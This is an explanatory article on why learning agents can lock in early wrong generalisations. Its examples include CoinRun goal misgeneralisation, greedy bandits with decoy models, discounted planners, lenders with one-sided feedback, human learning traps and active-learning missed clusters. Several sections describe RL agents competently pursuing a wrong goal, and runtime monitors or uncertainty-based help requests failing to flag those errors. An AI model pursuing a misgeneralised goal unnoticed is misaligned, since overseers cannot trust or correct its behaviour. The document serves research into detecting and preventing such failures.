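# Early wrong generalisations in learning agents, and why later queries may not correct them

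## What agents learn, how they ask, and how an error can stay hidden

A learning agent is a program or machine that acts, observes what happens, and changes how it acts as a result. Examples include a robot that finds its way round a hospital, a program that learns a video game from its score, and a language model that carries out a task with a web browser and a notebook. An agent's learned knowledge is everything it has acquired from data and acts on. This can include a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation), a model of how the world behaves, a model of what people want, and notes it stored earlier.

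Situations rarely repeat exactly, so an agent has to generalise, applying what it learned from the cases it observed to cases it has not observed. Generalisation makes learning useful, but an agent can generalise wrongly even when every observation was accurate.

A query is any step an agent takes to get information, such as asking a person a question, requesting a label (the right answer for one example, such as "malignant" for one photograph of a mole) or trying an action to see the result. A conventional image classifier makes no queries, since it learns from a collection that somebody else put together. An agent's data are self-selected, because its queries and movements depend on what it already believes. Similarly, somebody who decides a restaurant's food is bad after one meal, and never goes back, misses the visit that might prove them wrong. When a wrong belief prevents an agent from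 collecting or using the evidence that would correct it, the agent is in a state called lock-in.

### Why early data fit more than one rule

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain that the problem arises because two settings of a neural network's internal numbers can both score well on the training data and still produce different behaviour later. Which setting training produces depends on inductive bias, meaning the built-in tendencies of the network and the training method, and on chance, such as the random numbers training started from.

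In their simplest example, which uses no neural network, an assistant tries to infer Alice's taste in flights from two past bookings. Both times she chose a non-stop night flight over alternatives that had a stop. The assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Weights of −1, −5 and −3 reproduce her choices and match her true tastes, since she dislikes all three, stops most of all. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 reproduce the same choices but would mean that she likes expensive night flights. Both sets fit because her dislike of stops outweighed everything else in the two bookings. Given a new list of flights, an assistant that settles on the second set will book the one she would like least.

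The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, so an agent that aims for the coin and one that aims for the right-hand end earn the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right end, using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. When they then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, getting past enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before. This combination of surviving competence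 and a wrong goal is now usually called goal misgeneralisation.

The researchers also tested which wrong rule the agent had learned by making the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". The same training had taught a different wrong rule to the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Its estimates peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

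Shah and colleagues later replicated the finding over ten training runs. Their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it had collected most of its coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often such accidents happen. A script that only moves right got the moved coin in 55.50% of levels, and their standard agent got it only slightly more often, in 59.13%.

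One also cannot tell from the data which rule an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect the wrong rule to have an advantage when it relies on simpler features or is rewarded more often than the intended one, but this is only a tendency. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on coloured shapes and found that shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent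 that pursues the different one in other environments. The lemma does not give a probability for this outcome.

This also happens outside games. Shah and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it.

### The robot and the wet floor

CoinRun shows ambiguity in the data, which is only one of the two parts of lock-in. The experimenters chose where to put the coin, and after they moved it, the agent learned nothing and could not ask questions. An invented example illustrates the other part.

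A delivery robot has encountered shiny floors only when they were dry, and it concludes that shiny floors are safe. It asks a human operator whenever its confidence that a crossing is safe falls below 90%. Its confidence on shiny floors is 98%, so it never asks about them. It is less confident on carpets, and the operator regularly answers its questions about them.

On 1% of trips the shiny floor is wet, and each wet crossing has a 20% chance of a fall that destroys the robot. The chance of a fall on any one trip is therefore 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, and the chance of a trip without a fall is 0.998. Suppose that trips are independent and that the robot's belief about shiny floors stays as it is. Then the chance of at least one fall within 1,000 trips is

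1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. It passes 50% at around trip 350. The number of carpet questions appears nowhere in the formula, so the operator could answer ten of them or ten thousand. (An audit, a check of cases chosen independently of the learner's own confidence, would change the odds.)

Across wet and dry floors together, 99.8% of crossings end safely, so the robot's 98% estimate is not too high on average. It is too high only for wet floors, where the true figure is 80%. If the robot distinguished wet floors from dry ones and rated them correctly, its estimate for wet floors would fall below its threshold and it would ask. Instead, each safe crossing of a wet floor adds to its evidence that shiny floors are safe.

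Real robots can carry better instruments than this. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that checks for sequences of unfamiliar observations and for uncertainty about which action to take. It needs only a few successful runs to set up. Such a monitor might well stop the delivery robot at the edge of a puddle, but it measures familiarity using the robot's internal encoding of the scene. If training produced an encoding in which wet shine and dry shine look alike, the monitor would probably not react.

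### How later queries fail to repair the error

The robot goes wrong because it never asks the relevant question. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in CoinRun. Their agent had trained on levels with the coin at the end, and could ask an expert for help whenever its choice of action looked uncertain. The expert was a second agent trained on levels where the coin had been moved. Help improved the results, but the agent rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the five uncertainty measures they tried.

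After a further experiment, they attributed this to the agent never having learned to represent the coin. To see how much room for improvement was left, they trained a separate program on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the expert. With the raw picture as input, it called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. With only the agent's internal representation as input, it called less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and its calls came mostly near ledges. If the coin is missing from the representation, no measure of doubt computed from that representation can respond to it.

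Experiments from 2026 by Czempin and colleagues, summarised in Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, complicate this a little. In these experiments the expert, once called, kept control for the rest of the level. One simple confidence measure now did comparatively well, as did asking with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar input still did no better than random asking. Plaut adds that asking after a while works in CoinRun only because running to the wall does no harm.

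A well-chosen question can help an agent considerably. Armstrong and colleagues tested their company's proprietary method, which derived two candidate goals from the old rewards and from unrewarded exploration of 50 new levels. A person then provided a single bit of information by picking the right goal from a pair of pictures, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued the average of both goals, without asking, got it in 65.42%. The question therefore added about six percentage points, and using both candidate goals had already added about as much over the standard agent.

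Sometimes a learner receives an answer but does not change enough in response. Suppose the operator tells the delivery robot that one shiny floor was dangerous, and its confidence drops from 98% to 95%. Its confidence is still above the threshold, so its behaviour does not change. Shah and colleagues report a more extreme case. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, even though the agent's inputs included its own past reward. It scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

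Brown and Young's results suggest something similar. Their agents, trained on one object and then on another, kept a preference for features of the first. When the two goals shared a feature, this preference hindered the learning of whatever was new. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the second stage of training never penalised the old preference. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists a related failure in agents that plan in steps, in which the agent commits early to a flawed plan and its later reflection rationalises or entrenches that plan.

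Sometimes the answer comes after the harm. The delivery robot's fall shows clearly that it was wrong, but the robot is destroyed and cannot use the information. OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford, found a smaller version of this problem when it studied CoinRun agents that fall into lava. A jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent cannot steer in mid-air, so it has to ask for help before it jumps. The group trained five agents and used the disagreement between them as a warning sign. This helped to predict a disaster one step ahead, but was less helpful over a window of ten steps.

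### When an early error corrects itself

Children and robots both form hasty rules early on, but most of these errors do not last. An agent tends to correct an error if its ordinary activity takes it into cases where the wrong rule fails, the result is visible, the agent gives that result enough weight, and both the agent and its surroundings survive the failure. If the delivery robot were padded so that a fall only delayed it by a minute, the same 86% would be its chance of meeting at least one clear correction within 1,000 trips.

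How often the agent has to meet such cases varies. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that random coin positions in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the outcome, and Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why small shares can fail. If rewards range from 0 to 1, and the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest. Its average loss is therefore at most α, so training that stops within a margin ε of the best possible average can leave the wrong goal in place whenever α is no larger than ε. In their three tasks, ordinary training needed a share of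 about 10% in two and about 1% in the third.

Those figures assume a fixed mix of levels. The same researchers also had a second program choose levels by regret, which is how much less reward the agent earns than the best policy would. This program favours the levels where the error shows, whereas self-selected data usually leave them out. In most of their tests, this method removed the wrong goal at shares of these levels where ordinary training kept it. In the most complex task, though, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best achievable reward badly. The method also needs a reliable reward in the rare cases, and levels in which those cases can occur. Plaut doubts that training can ever cover everything, because new situations keep arising. For example, a coffee-making robot that has only worked on clear surfaces cannot tell whether breaking a vase is good,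 bad or neutral.

An agent that keeps learning while it acts may still have to generate the experience that would correct its errors. A greedy learner, which always takes the action it currently estimates to be best, will test an over-optimistic rule by acting on it, but will not return to an option it has wrongly rejected. Shah and colleagues observed an over-optimistic rule being tested this way in a small simulated forest, where an agent earned reward by chopping trees, and trees grew back faster when more were left standing. As the agent improved, it cut down nearly all the trees, received almost no reward for a long period, and then learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

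## Acting on the best current estimate

A greedy learner's failure to return to an option it has wrongly rejected is easiest to see in the bandit problem. The learner repeatedly chooses among the same few options. Each option gives random rewards around an average that the learner does not know, and the learner sees only the reward from the option it chose. Each choice is therefore both a way to earn a reward and a query. A greedy learner considers only the reward when choosing, and here it estimates each option's value as the average reward that option has given so far.

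Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 50%, and a greedy learner starts with one trial of each. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails and B succeeds. A's average is then 0 and B's is 1, so the learner picks B. It keeps picking B forever, because that one success keeps B's average above 0 however many failures follow, and A's average cannot change while the learner never tries A. Over 1,000 further choices, this learner gets about 100 fewer successes than if it had always picked A. Since this happens one time in five, the average loss across all greedy learners is at least 20 successes per 1,000 choices. The total is higher than 20 because a learner with a luckier start can still get stuck later.

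If the learner had overrated B instead, further trials of B would have corrected the error, as felling trees corrected the agent's error in the simulated forest. In 2001, Denrell and March named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too.

More data at the start helps less than one might expect, because a greedy learner can abandon A for good even if A doesn't fail every time. With ten trials of each option, the chance that A fails in all ten is only 0.4^10, or about 0.0001, but it is enough that A's early average falls somewhat below B's true rate and B's average then stays above A's. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that with N initial trials of each option, the chance that a greedy learner never picks the better one again is at least of order 1/√N, so quadrupling the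 data only halves this bound. The result holds while the gap between the two averages is small compared with 1/√N, and once N is large enough to reveal the gap reliably, the bound falls exponentially.

A correct prior does not protect the learner either. Suppose a learner's prior puts the expected payout of option 1 at 0.6 and of option 2 at 0.5, and the true averages are in fact drawn from that prior. Banihashem and colleagues show that if the learner always takes the option with the higher expected payout, the probability that it never tries option 2 is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. To see why, let Z be the learner's current estimate of option 1's advantage. New evidence moves Z up or down, but its average stays at 0.1. The learner switches to option 2 only when Z has fallen to 0 or below, so the runs in which it never switches must contribute at least 0.1 to that average. Since Z cannot exceed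 1, those runs must have a probability of at least 0.1. In some of them option 2 really is worse, and the learner loses nothing. But if the prior leaves some minimum probability density on every combination of averages, enough of the runs are mistakes for the expected loss to grow in proportion to the number of choices.

### When one option carries information about another

In these examples, trying B reveals nothing about A. But most agents generalise from one option to another, which can either lead a greedy learner to the better option or keep it on a worse one. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when each happens.

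Their learner starts with a finite list of candidate models. Each model f gives an average reward f(a) to every option a, and one model on the list, f*, is true. In each round the learner finds the model with the smallest total squared error on the data so far, and takes the option which that model ranks best. Let a* be the option that is really best. A decoy is a model f_dec, with its own best option a_dec, for which

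f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*)

The decoy ranks an inferior option highest and correctly predicts that option's reward. A learner that acts on the decoy will choose that option, receive the predicted reward, and get no evidence that the decoy is wrong.

An inferior option is self-identifiable if knowing its true average reward is enough to show that it is inferior. This means that every model on the list that gives the option its true average reward also ranks another option above it. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior options are, which is true exactly when the list contains no decoy.

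Suppose options A and B have true success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, and the only other candidate model is A = 0.3, B = 0.5. That model is a decoy because it ranks B above A and gives B's correct success rate. The learner's first trial of A has a 20% chance of failing. If it fails, the observed rate of 0 is closer to 0.3 than to 0.8, so the decoy fits better and the learner chooses B. The learner is then locked in, because both models give B the same rate and B's results can never distinguish them. Lock-in can also follow a first success if the next trial of A fails, since A's average is then 0.5, which is again closer to 0.3. This adds another 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percentage points to the chance of lock-in.

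Other false models do no lasting harm. If a learner believed A = 0.3, B = 0.6, it would also choose B, but would then find that B yields 0.5, not 0.6. A learner that believed A = 0.9, B = 0.5 would choose A, which is the right choice anyway.

Now suppose the learner knows in advance that the two rates sum to 1.3. It can then rule out the decoy, whose rates sum to 0.8. Each trial of B also gives it information about A, because if it finds that B's rate is 0.5, it can conclude that A's is 0.8. The greedy learner still never explores on purpose, but it can now learn A's rate without doing so.

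Slivkins and colleagues prove that this distinction decides every case of this kind. Their Theorem 3 uses K for the number of options, T₀ for the number of initial trials, and Γ(f) for the smallest non-zero difference between model f and any other candidate on any option. O(·) hides a constant factor. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy learner's expected regret after t rounds is at most

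T₀ + (K / Γ(f*))² · O(log t)

whatever the initial data were. The logarithm grows so slowly that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the list contains a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each option, then it chooses the decoy's option in every later round with a probability p of at least

e^(−O(K / Γ(f_dec)²))

Its expected regret is then at least (t − T₀) · p · (f*(a*) − f*(a_dec)), which grows in proportion to time.

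To prove the first half of the theorem, suppose the learner keeps choosing an inferior option. After enough trials, the option's average reward is within Γ/2 of its true value, and any model that gives the option a different value fits the data worse than the true model. The best-fitting model must therefore give the option its true value. By self-identifiability, that model must also rank the option as inferior, so the learner stops choosing it.

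The second half requires two unlucky events. The results of the initial trials of all the other options must be close to the decoy's predictions, and the running average of the decoy's own option must stay close to its true value from then on. Each event has a positive probability, and the two are independent because they concern different options, so the probability that both occur is also positive.

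This lower bound can be far below the true probability. In the two-option example, K is 2 and Γ is 0.5, so if the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be e^(−8), about 0.0003. With the bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 1 that the theorem assumes, the true probability is about 40%. The theorem therefore establishes that lock-in can happen, but does not give a good estimate of how often. Slivkins and colleagues note that the probability could be very small in some problems.

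In most of the standard bandit problems that Slivkins and colleagues examined, almost every instance has a decoy. For example, a shop might know that its profit follows an upside-down parabola as the price varies, and how sharply the parabola curves, but not where the peak is. Suppose the true peak is a profit of 0.60 at a price of 0.5, and profit falls by the square of the distance from that price. The same parabola moved left and down, so that its peak is 0.59 at a price of 0.4, is a decoy. A shop that believes in it will charge 0.4 and earn exactly the 0.59 it expects. It loses only 0.01 per sale period, but with a decoy that peaks at a price of 0.2 it would lose 0.09.

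When a greedy learner succeeds, the structure of the problem is mostly responsible. Slivkins and colleagues show that in a self-identifiable problem, any learner succeeds in the same sense if it stops choosing options that its data have shown to be inferior. They extend the theorem to learners that choose whole policies and observe everything that happens along the way, which covers episodic reinforcement learning. All of these results assume that the true model is one of the candidates the learner considers.

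### What it takes to keep exploring

The usual remedies make a learner sometimes choose options that do not currently look best. The simplest is random exploration, where the learner picks an option at random in, say, 10% of rounds. In the example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, half of those random picks go to the worse option, so a learner that has found the better one still loses about 5 successes per 1,000 choices. That is less than the 20 that the greedy learner loses to its one accident, but the loss continues indefinitely unless the learner explores less as it learns more.

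In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the learner keeps a probability distribution over each option's average. It draws one value from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. After the unlucky start in which A failed and B succeeded, a learner that began with a flat prior still tries A in the next round with probability 1/6. As evidence builds up, the distributions narrow and the learner rarely picks the clearly worse option.

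An optimistic learner adds a bonus to each option's average. The bonus shrinks each time the learner tries that option, so the favourite's bonus falls while an ignored option keeps its own. Banihashem and colleagues studied how large this bonus has to be. They used a standard confidence interval, which runs from √(η/n) below an option's average to √(η/n) above it, where n is the number of times the option has been tried and η sets the width. An optimistic learner ranks options by the top of the interval, a pessimistic one by the bottom and a greedy one by the middle.

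With the same two options, a wider interval makes the agent less likely to abandon A after early failures. If A has failed k times and never succeeded, the top of its interval is √(η/k). Suppose B's average has settled near 0.5, with the top of its interval a little higher. The agent stops choosing A once √(η/k) drops below 0.5, which happens when k is greater than 4η. With η = 1, this can happen after five failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.4^5, or about 1%. With η = 2, it takes nine failures, and the probability is about 0.03%. The risk falls exponentially as η grows, but it stays above zero at any fixed η.

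Banihashem and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If a learner ranks options by any values inside their intervals, it fails with probability at least e^(−O(η)), so its regret over T rounds is at least proportional to T · e^(−O(η)). For optimistic learners, they prove a matching upper limit of order T · e^(−Ω(η)) + η for a given pair of options, where Ω, like O, hides a constant. η has to increase in line with log T to keep the first term from growing with T. UCB1, the standard optimistic algorithm, does this, and its regret grows only as fast as log T. The extra optimism is modest, since log T only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. Pessimistic learners, which rank options by the bottom of the interval, fail about as often as greedy ones, however pessimistic they are.

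Banihashem and colleagues had in mind a website where each customer reads all earlier reviews, picks one of two products and leaves a review. No customer has a reason to try a doubtful product for the benefit of later customers, so the crowd behaves like one greedy learner. A few optimists can change this by trying the better product often enough for its record to become reliable, after which even the pessimists stop preferring the worse one. If a random share q of the customers is optimistic, the second term of the limit becomes η/q, while the first stays the same. If only 1% of customers are optimists, the second term is a hundred times larger than if all of them were, but it still does not grow with the number of customers. This calculation holds only if every customer sees every result. It also applies to a single learner that acts optimistically in a random 1% of rounds.

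All of these methods have drawbacks. Slivkins and colleagues point out that the user who receives an experimental choice bears the risk while later users get most of the benefit, that exploration makes a system harder to build, and that a platform cannot force its customers to try new products. A single experimental step may also permanently disable an agent such as the delivery robot.

### Planners that choose to stop

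Even a learner that plans perfectly, taking into account what each piece of information is worth, can settle permanently on a worse option if it values rewards less the later they arrive. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), Rothschild showed that a shop choosing between two prices, without knowing how many customers will buy at each, may settle on the worse price for good even if it follows the best possible plan. Brezzi and Lai, in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (2000), extended the result to discounted bandit problems much more generally. Economists call this incomplete learning, meaning that with positive probability the learner chooses the best option only finitely many times, even if it goes on choosing for ever.

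The reason is that information has a limited value to such a learner. Suppose a familiar option pays 0.5 per round. A new option succeeds either 80% or 20% of the time, and the learner initially thinks the two equally likely. A reward that arrives one round later counts for 90% as much. If p is the current probability that the new option is the good one, another try pays 0.2 + 0.6p on average, so it costs 0.3 − 0.6p compared with the familiar option. The most that could come of it is that the learner discovers the truth at once. If the new option is good, the learner then gains 0.3 in every later round, which is worth 0.3 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.7 today. Another try therefore cannot pay if

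0.3 − 0.6p > 2.7p

which means that p is below 1/11.

Each failure divides the odds that the option is good by four, and each success multiplies them by four. Once failures outnumber successes by two, the odds are 1 to 16 and p is 1/17, so the planner stops trying the option. When failures lead by only one, p is 0.2 and another try is still worthwhile. If the new option is good, the chance that failures ever lead by two is (0.2/0.8)², or about 6%. The planner then accepts 0.5 per round for ever, although 0.8 was available.

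A more patient planner runs a smaller risk, but still some. If each round's reward counts for 99% as much as the previous round's, the planner stops trying the option by the time failures outnumber successes by four, if not sooner, and the probability that it wrongly gives up a good option is at least 0.4%. The planner's reasoning is sound in either case, since no other plan has a higher expected value by its own standard. Its designers, however, may care more about the distant future than its discount rate implies.

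### When variety replaces exploration

Greedy learning is sometimes safe when the cases vary enough. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a description of each case before it chooses, as a news site knows something about a reader before it recommends an article. Different cases call for different choices, so even a greedy learner tries many of them. A decoy in this setting has to predict the result of its own recommendation correctly in every case, which is harder.

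The flight assistant from the first section scores flights by a weighted sum of cost, stops and night travel. Suppose it books flights greedily and Alice rates each one afterwards. If the flights on offer vary enough in all three respects, her ratings will eventually give it three independent equations for its three weights, which rule out every wrong set of weights. Slivkins and colleagues prove a general version of this: when rewards are weighted sums, the problem is self-identifiable if the description of every option varies in all directions, independently of the other options. Very small variations are enough in principle, but in practice they make learning slow. Earlier work that Slivkins and colleagues cite adds random noise of size σ to the descriptions and obtains a regret bound of order √T/σ, so reducing the noise to a tenth makes the bound ten times larger.

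Variety among the options does not help if every option the assistant chooses lacks the feature it is wrong about. Suppose only one airline offers beds, and the assistant has wrongly concluded that Alice dislikes them. It will never book that airline, and the other flights, however varied, give it no evidence about beds. Slivkins and colleagues construct a decoy of this form, which assigns a weight of −1 to a feature that only one option has and whose true weight is 1.

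The reassuring result depends on the weighted sum as much as on the variety. If the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar rewards, decoys are again the usual situation, because what it learns in one region is little help in predicting rewards in a distant one. A neural network does not assume a weighted sum, so the result does not automatically apply to it. Slivkins and colleagues cite large experiments with greedy learners on contextual problems, in which exploration was necessary in some settings but the greedy learner did well in others.

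### When saying no reveals nothing

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. This is called one-sided feedback, and it makes variety among the applicants much less useful, because the lender never learns whether any of those it rejected would have repaid.

Suppose a lender grants loans to groups whose estimated repayment rate is at least 90%. Freelancers actually repay 95% of the time, but the chance that two or more of the first ten default is about 8.6%. If that happens, the lender estimates their rate at 80% or less and rejects all later freelancers, so the estimate never changes. Checking the lender's forecasts against the loans it granted will not reveal the problem, since its forecasts for those loans may be accurate.

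The lender could guess how rejected applicants would have repaid from similar applicants it accepted, but this assumes that the two groups really are alike. A more reliable method is to grant loans to a small random sample of those it would otherwise reject. This is an audit in the sense used earlier, and it costs the lender money if the estimate was right.

People also fall into what Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call learning traps, which are false beliefs that remain stable despite long experience. Participants saw a series of objects, such as cartoon insects, that differed in features like the number of wings or stripes. They could approach each object and win or lose money, or avoid it and learn nothing. An object was bad only if it had two particular features together. About 20% of participants learned this rule, while about 45% settled on a broader one and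 avoided every object with one of the two features.

The broader rule is wrong, but people who follow it get a reward each time they approach and never suffer a loss, and participants were typically convinced that they had mastered the task. If all combinations of the two features are equally common, these participants avoid half of the objects when only a quarter are bad, and miss a third of the possible gains. Rich and Gureckis attribute the trap to selective attention, because a person who decides early that one feature matters stops looking at the others. They tried several interventions that should have reduced the problem, but people still fell into the trap.

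Two later experiments tested where the false rule comes from and whether people need to avoid things to keep it. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025), participants played beekeepers, gaining one point for a safe bee and losing three for a dangerous one. Two groups of 75 people saw the bees in random order. In the group that learned each bee's type even after avoiding it, 5.3% were using a one-feature rule in the final test, compared with 21.3% in the group that learned it only after approaching.

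Other groups saw the first 24 bees in a fixed order. One order introduced dangerous bees before participants had met all the safe kinds, so that a single feature seemed to explain the danger. The next six bees contradicted this explanation, but a participant who already believed it would avoid them and get no feedback. When participants got feedback only on bees they approached, 42.7% of this group ended up with a one-feature rule, twice the share in the random-order group. Another order, meant to protect people, showed every safe kind before the first dangerous bee, and the share was 28.9%. This is lower than 42.7% but no lower than with a random order, so the experiment gives better evidence that a misleading start does harm than that a planned start prevents it. Liu and colleagues fitted a model of attention to the choices and found that early experience affected the trap by narrowing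 the range of features people attended to.

Further practice alone does little for people who are already trapped. In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) tested whether watching someone else helps. Participants first learned alone, in a version of the bee task where a sting cost five points. In a second phase, some of them could also see which bees a partner approached, but not what happened to the partner. Partners who use the correct rule and partners trapped by the other one-feature rule both regularly approach bees that a trapped participant avoids.

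The first experiment paired real people, but only seven trapped participants had a partner with the correct rule, and one of them escaped. Budiono and colleagues therefore used programmed partners in the second experiment. About a third of the trapped participants learned the correct rule after watching a partner who followed it, whereas none of those who continued alone did. Fewer than 10% learned it after watching a partner who followed the other one-feature rule, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Inattention does not explain the low numbers, since over 90% of participants missed at most one of twelve questions about what their partner had just done.

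In the third experiment, participants also read a description of their partner's rule. This time 80% of those with a correct partner escaped, as did over 30% of those whose partner had the other one-feature rule. The groups had about 25 to 30 people each, but the difference between 80% and a third is large, and it suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working out which rule the partner's choices followed. Some participants still had trouble judging how good the rule was. More than 15% of those whose partner had the other one-feature rule copied it, moving from one trap into another, although they had by then seen enough bees to work out the correct rule.

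## Asking only where the learner is unsure

A greedy learner gets information only as a by-product of seeking reward. In active learning, getting information is the whole purpose. The learner has a large pool of cases without labels, and each label costs money or an expert's time, so it chooses which ones to buy. The usual procedure is:

1. Pick a few cases from the pool at random and get their labels.
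2. Fit a classifier (a rule that assigns a label to every case) to the labels so far.
3. Request the label of the case nearest the classifier's boundary, where it switches from one label to the other.
4. Refit the classifier with the new label and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

In uncertainty sampling, the learner asks for the label of the case its classifier is least sure about, which is usually the one nearest the decision boundary. Some versions measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the classifier gives every label the same probability.

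A learner that asks only where it is unsure can need far fewer labels. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes cases that lie along a line, with one label below an unknown point and another above it. If a learner that requests labels at random needs a million of them to locate that point accurately enough, a learner that asks about the middle case and then keeps halving the remaining range needs about 20.

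### A group that never gets a question

That saving depends on a single cut-off fitting the cases. Dasgupta also gives an example where no single cut-off fits, with four groups of cases that make up 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. His groups are abstract, but they could represent pumps in a workshop, each with a vibration reading from 0 to 10. Opening a pump shows whether it is sound or worn.

| Group | Share of pumps | Vibration reading | True condition |
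|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 45% | 0 to 1 | sound |
| Faint | 5% | 1.2 to 1.4 | worn |
| Middling | 5% | 3 to 7 | sound below 5, worn above |
| Loud | 45% | 9 to 10 | worn |

The learner must choose one cut-off and call every pump above it worn. The best cut-off is about 1.1, just above the quiet pumps. With it, the learner misjudges only the unworn half of the middling group, which is 2.5% of all pumps.

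If the learner starts with ten random labels, the chance that none of them belongs to a faint pump is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Suppose all ten belong to quiet and loud pumps, and the learner puts its cut-off halfway between the highest reading from a pump it knows is sound and the lowest from a pump it knows is worn. The cut-off then falls between 4.5 and 5.5, among the middling pumps. The learner asks about the pump nearest the cut-off and moves the cut-off, but the nearest unlabelled pump is again a middling one. The cut-off gradually closes in on 5, where the error is 5% because the learner calls every faint pump sound.

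If the supply of pumps is unlimited, no number of labels corrects this, because there is always another middling pump closer to the cut-off than any faint one. In a pool of 10,000, the learner would have to ask about all 500 middling pumps before it asked about a faint one. The learner is therefore not consistent, since a consistent learner eventually reaches the best rule available to it when given unlimited labels.

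The learner's labels also make the wrong rule look better than the right one. The cut-off of 5 agrees with every label the learner has requested. The cut-off of 1.1 makes half as many errors across the whole pool, but it gets about half of the middling labels wrong. The cut-off of 5 therefore works much like a decoy in a bandit problem, because it correctly predicts every label it leads the learner to request.

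A more flexible classifier would not necessarily do better. One allowed three cut-offs could sort all the pumps correctly, but a single cut-off already fits the labels, so a learner biased towards simple rules does not need to add more.

### Missed clusters in text

Like the delivery robot, the pump learner computes its uncertainty from the same model that may be wrong. With two labels, entropy is 1 bit when the classifier gives each a probability of 50%, but only 0.14 bits when it gives one of them 98%. A case rated at 98% goes near the back of the queue even if the classifier is wrong, so a confident error is less likely to be corrected. An optimistic bandit learner avoids this because its bonus does not depend on how good an option looks.

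An active learner that requests labels only for cases it is unsure about can overlook a whole class, or a cluster of cases within a class. In text classification this is called the missed-cluster effect. If an archive is looking for articles about sport and its first examples are about football and tennis, the classifier may confidently rate articles about sailing as not about sport and never request labels for them.

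The bias also makes the problem hard to detect. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, considered projects that can deploy a classifier only if it performs well enough. They found that a training set built by active learning makes it hard to tell whether the classifier has learned a class, and gave evidence that no general and efficient method solves this. They also identified some situations where active learning can still succeed.

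The effect can be severe when the learner starts with no labels. *DEUCE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 420,000 encyclopedia summaries in 14 equally common classes. Each selection method chose 128 summaries to label, and a language model then trained on those. The model reached 95.0% accuracy with random choices but only 47.5% with the highest-entropy choices, which left out at least one class. A classifier that sorted six or seven of the 14 classes perfectly and got everything else wrong would score about the same.

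Entropy worked so poorly here because it came from a model that had not yet learned the task. It did no harm on film reviews with only two classes, where choosing by entropy scored 87.1% and choosing at random scored 86.6%.

Guo and colleagues' method starts from a pretrained language model's guesses about each text's class. It picks texts that differ in both wording and guessed class, with priority for selections that represent groups of similar texts the model is unsure about. With 32 labels it reached 86.0% on the encyclopedia summaries, compared with 67.1% for random choices. With 128 labels the advantage shrank to about two points. The method needs the class names in advance, so it cannot deliberately search for an unlisted class.

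Overall accuracy can hide a missed class. In another of their tests, on questions divided unevenly into six classes, a method that chose texts far from those already chosen left out at least one class. Its accuracy was still 87.6%, against 85.6% for random choices. Romberg (2023) argues that F1, a common score that balances false alarms against missed cases, also falls short when users need to find every class or identify rare cases. She proposes four measures that reflect those needs.

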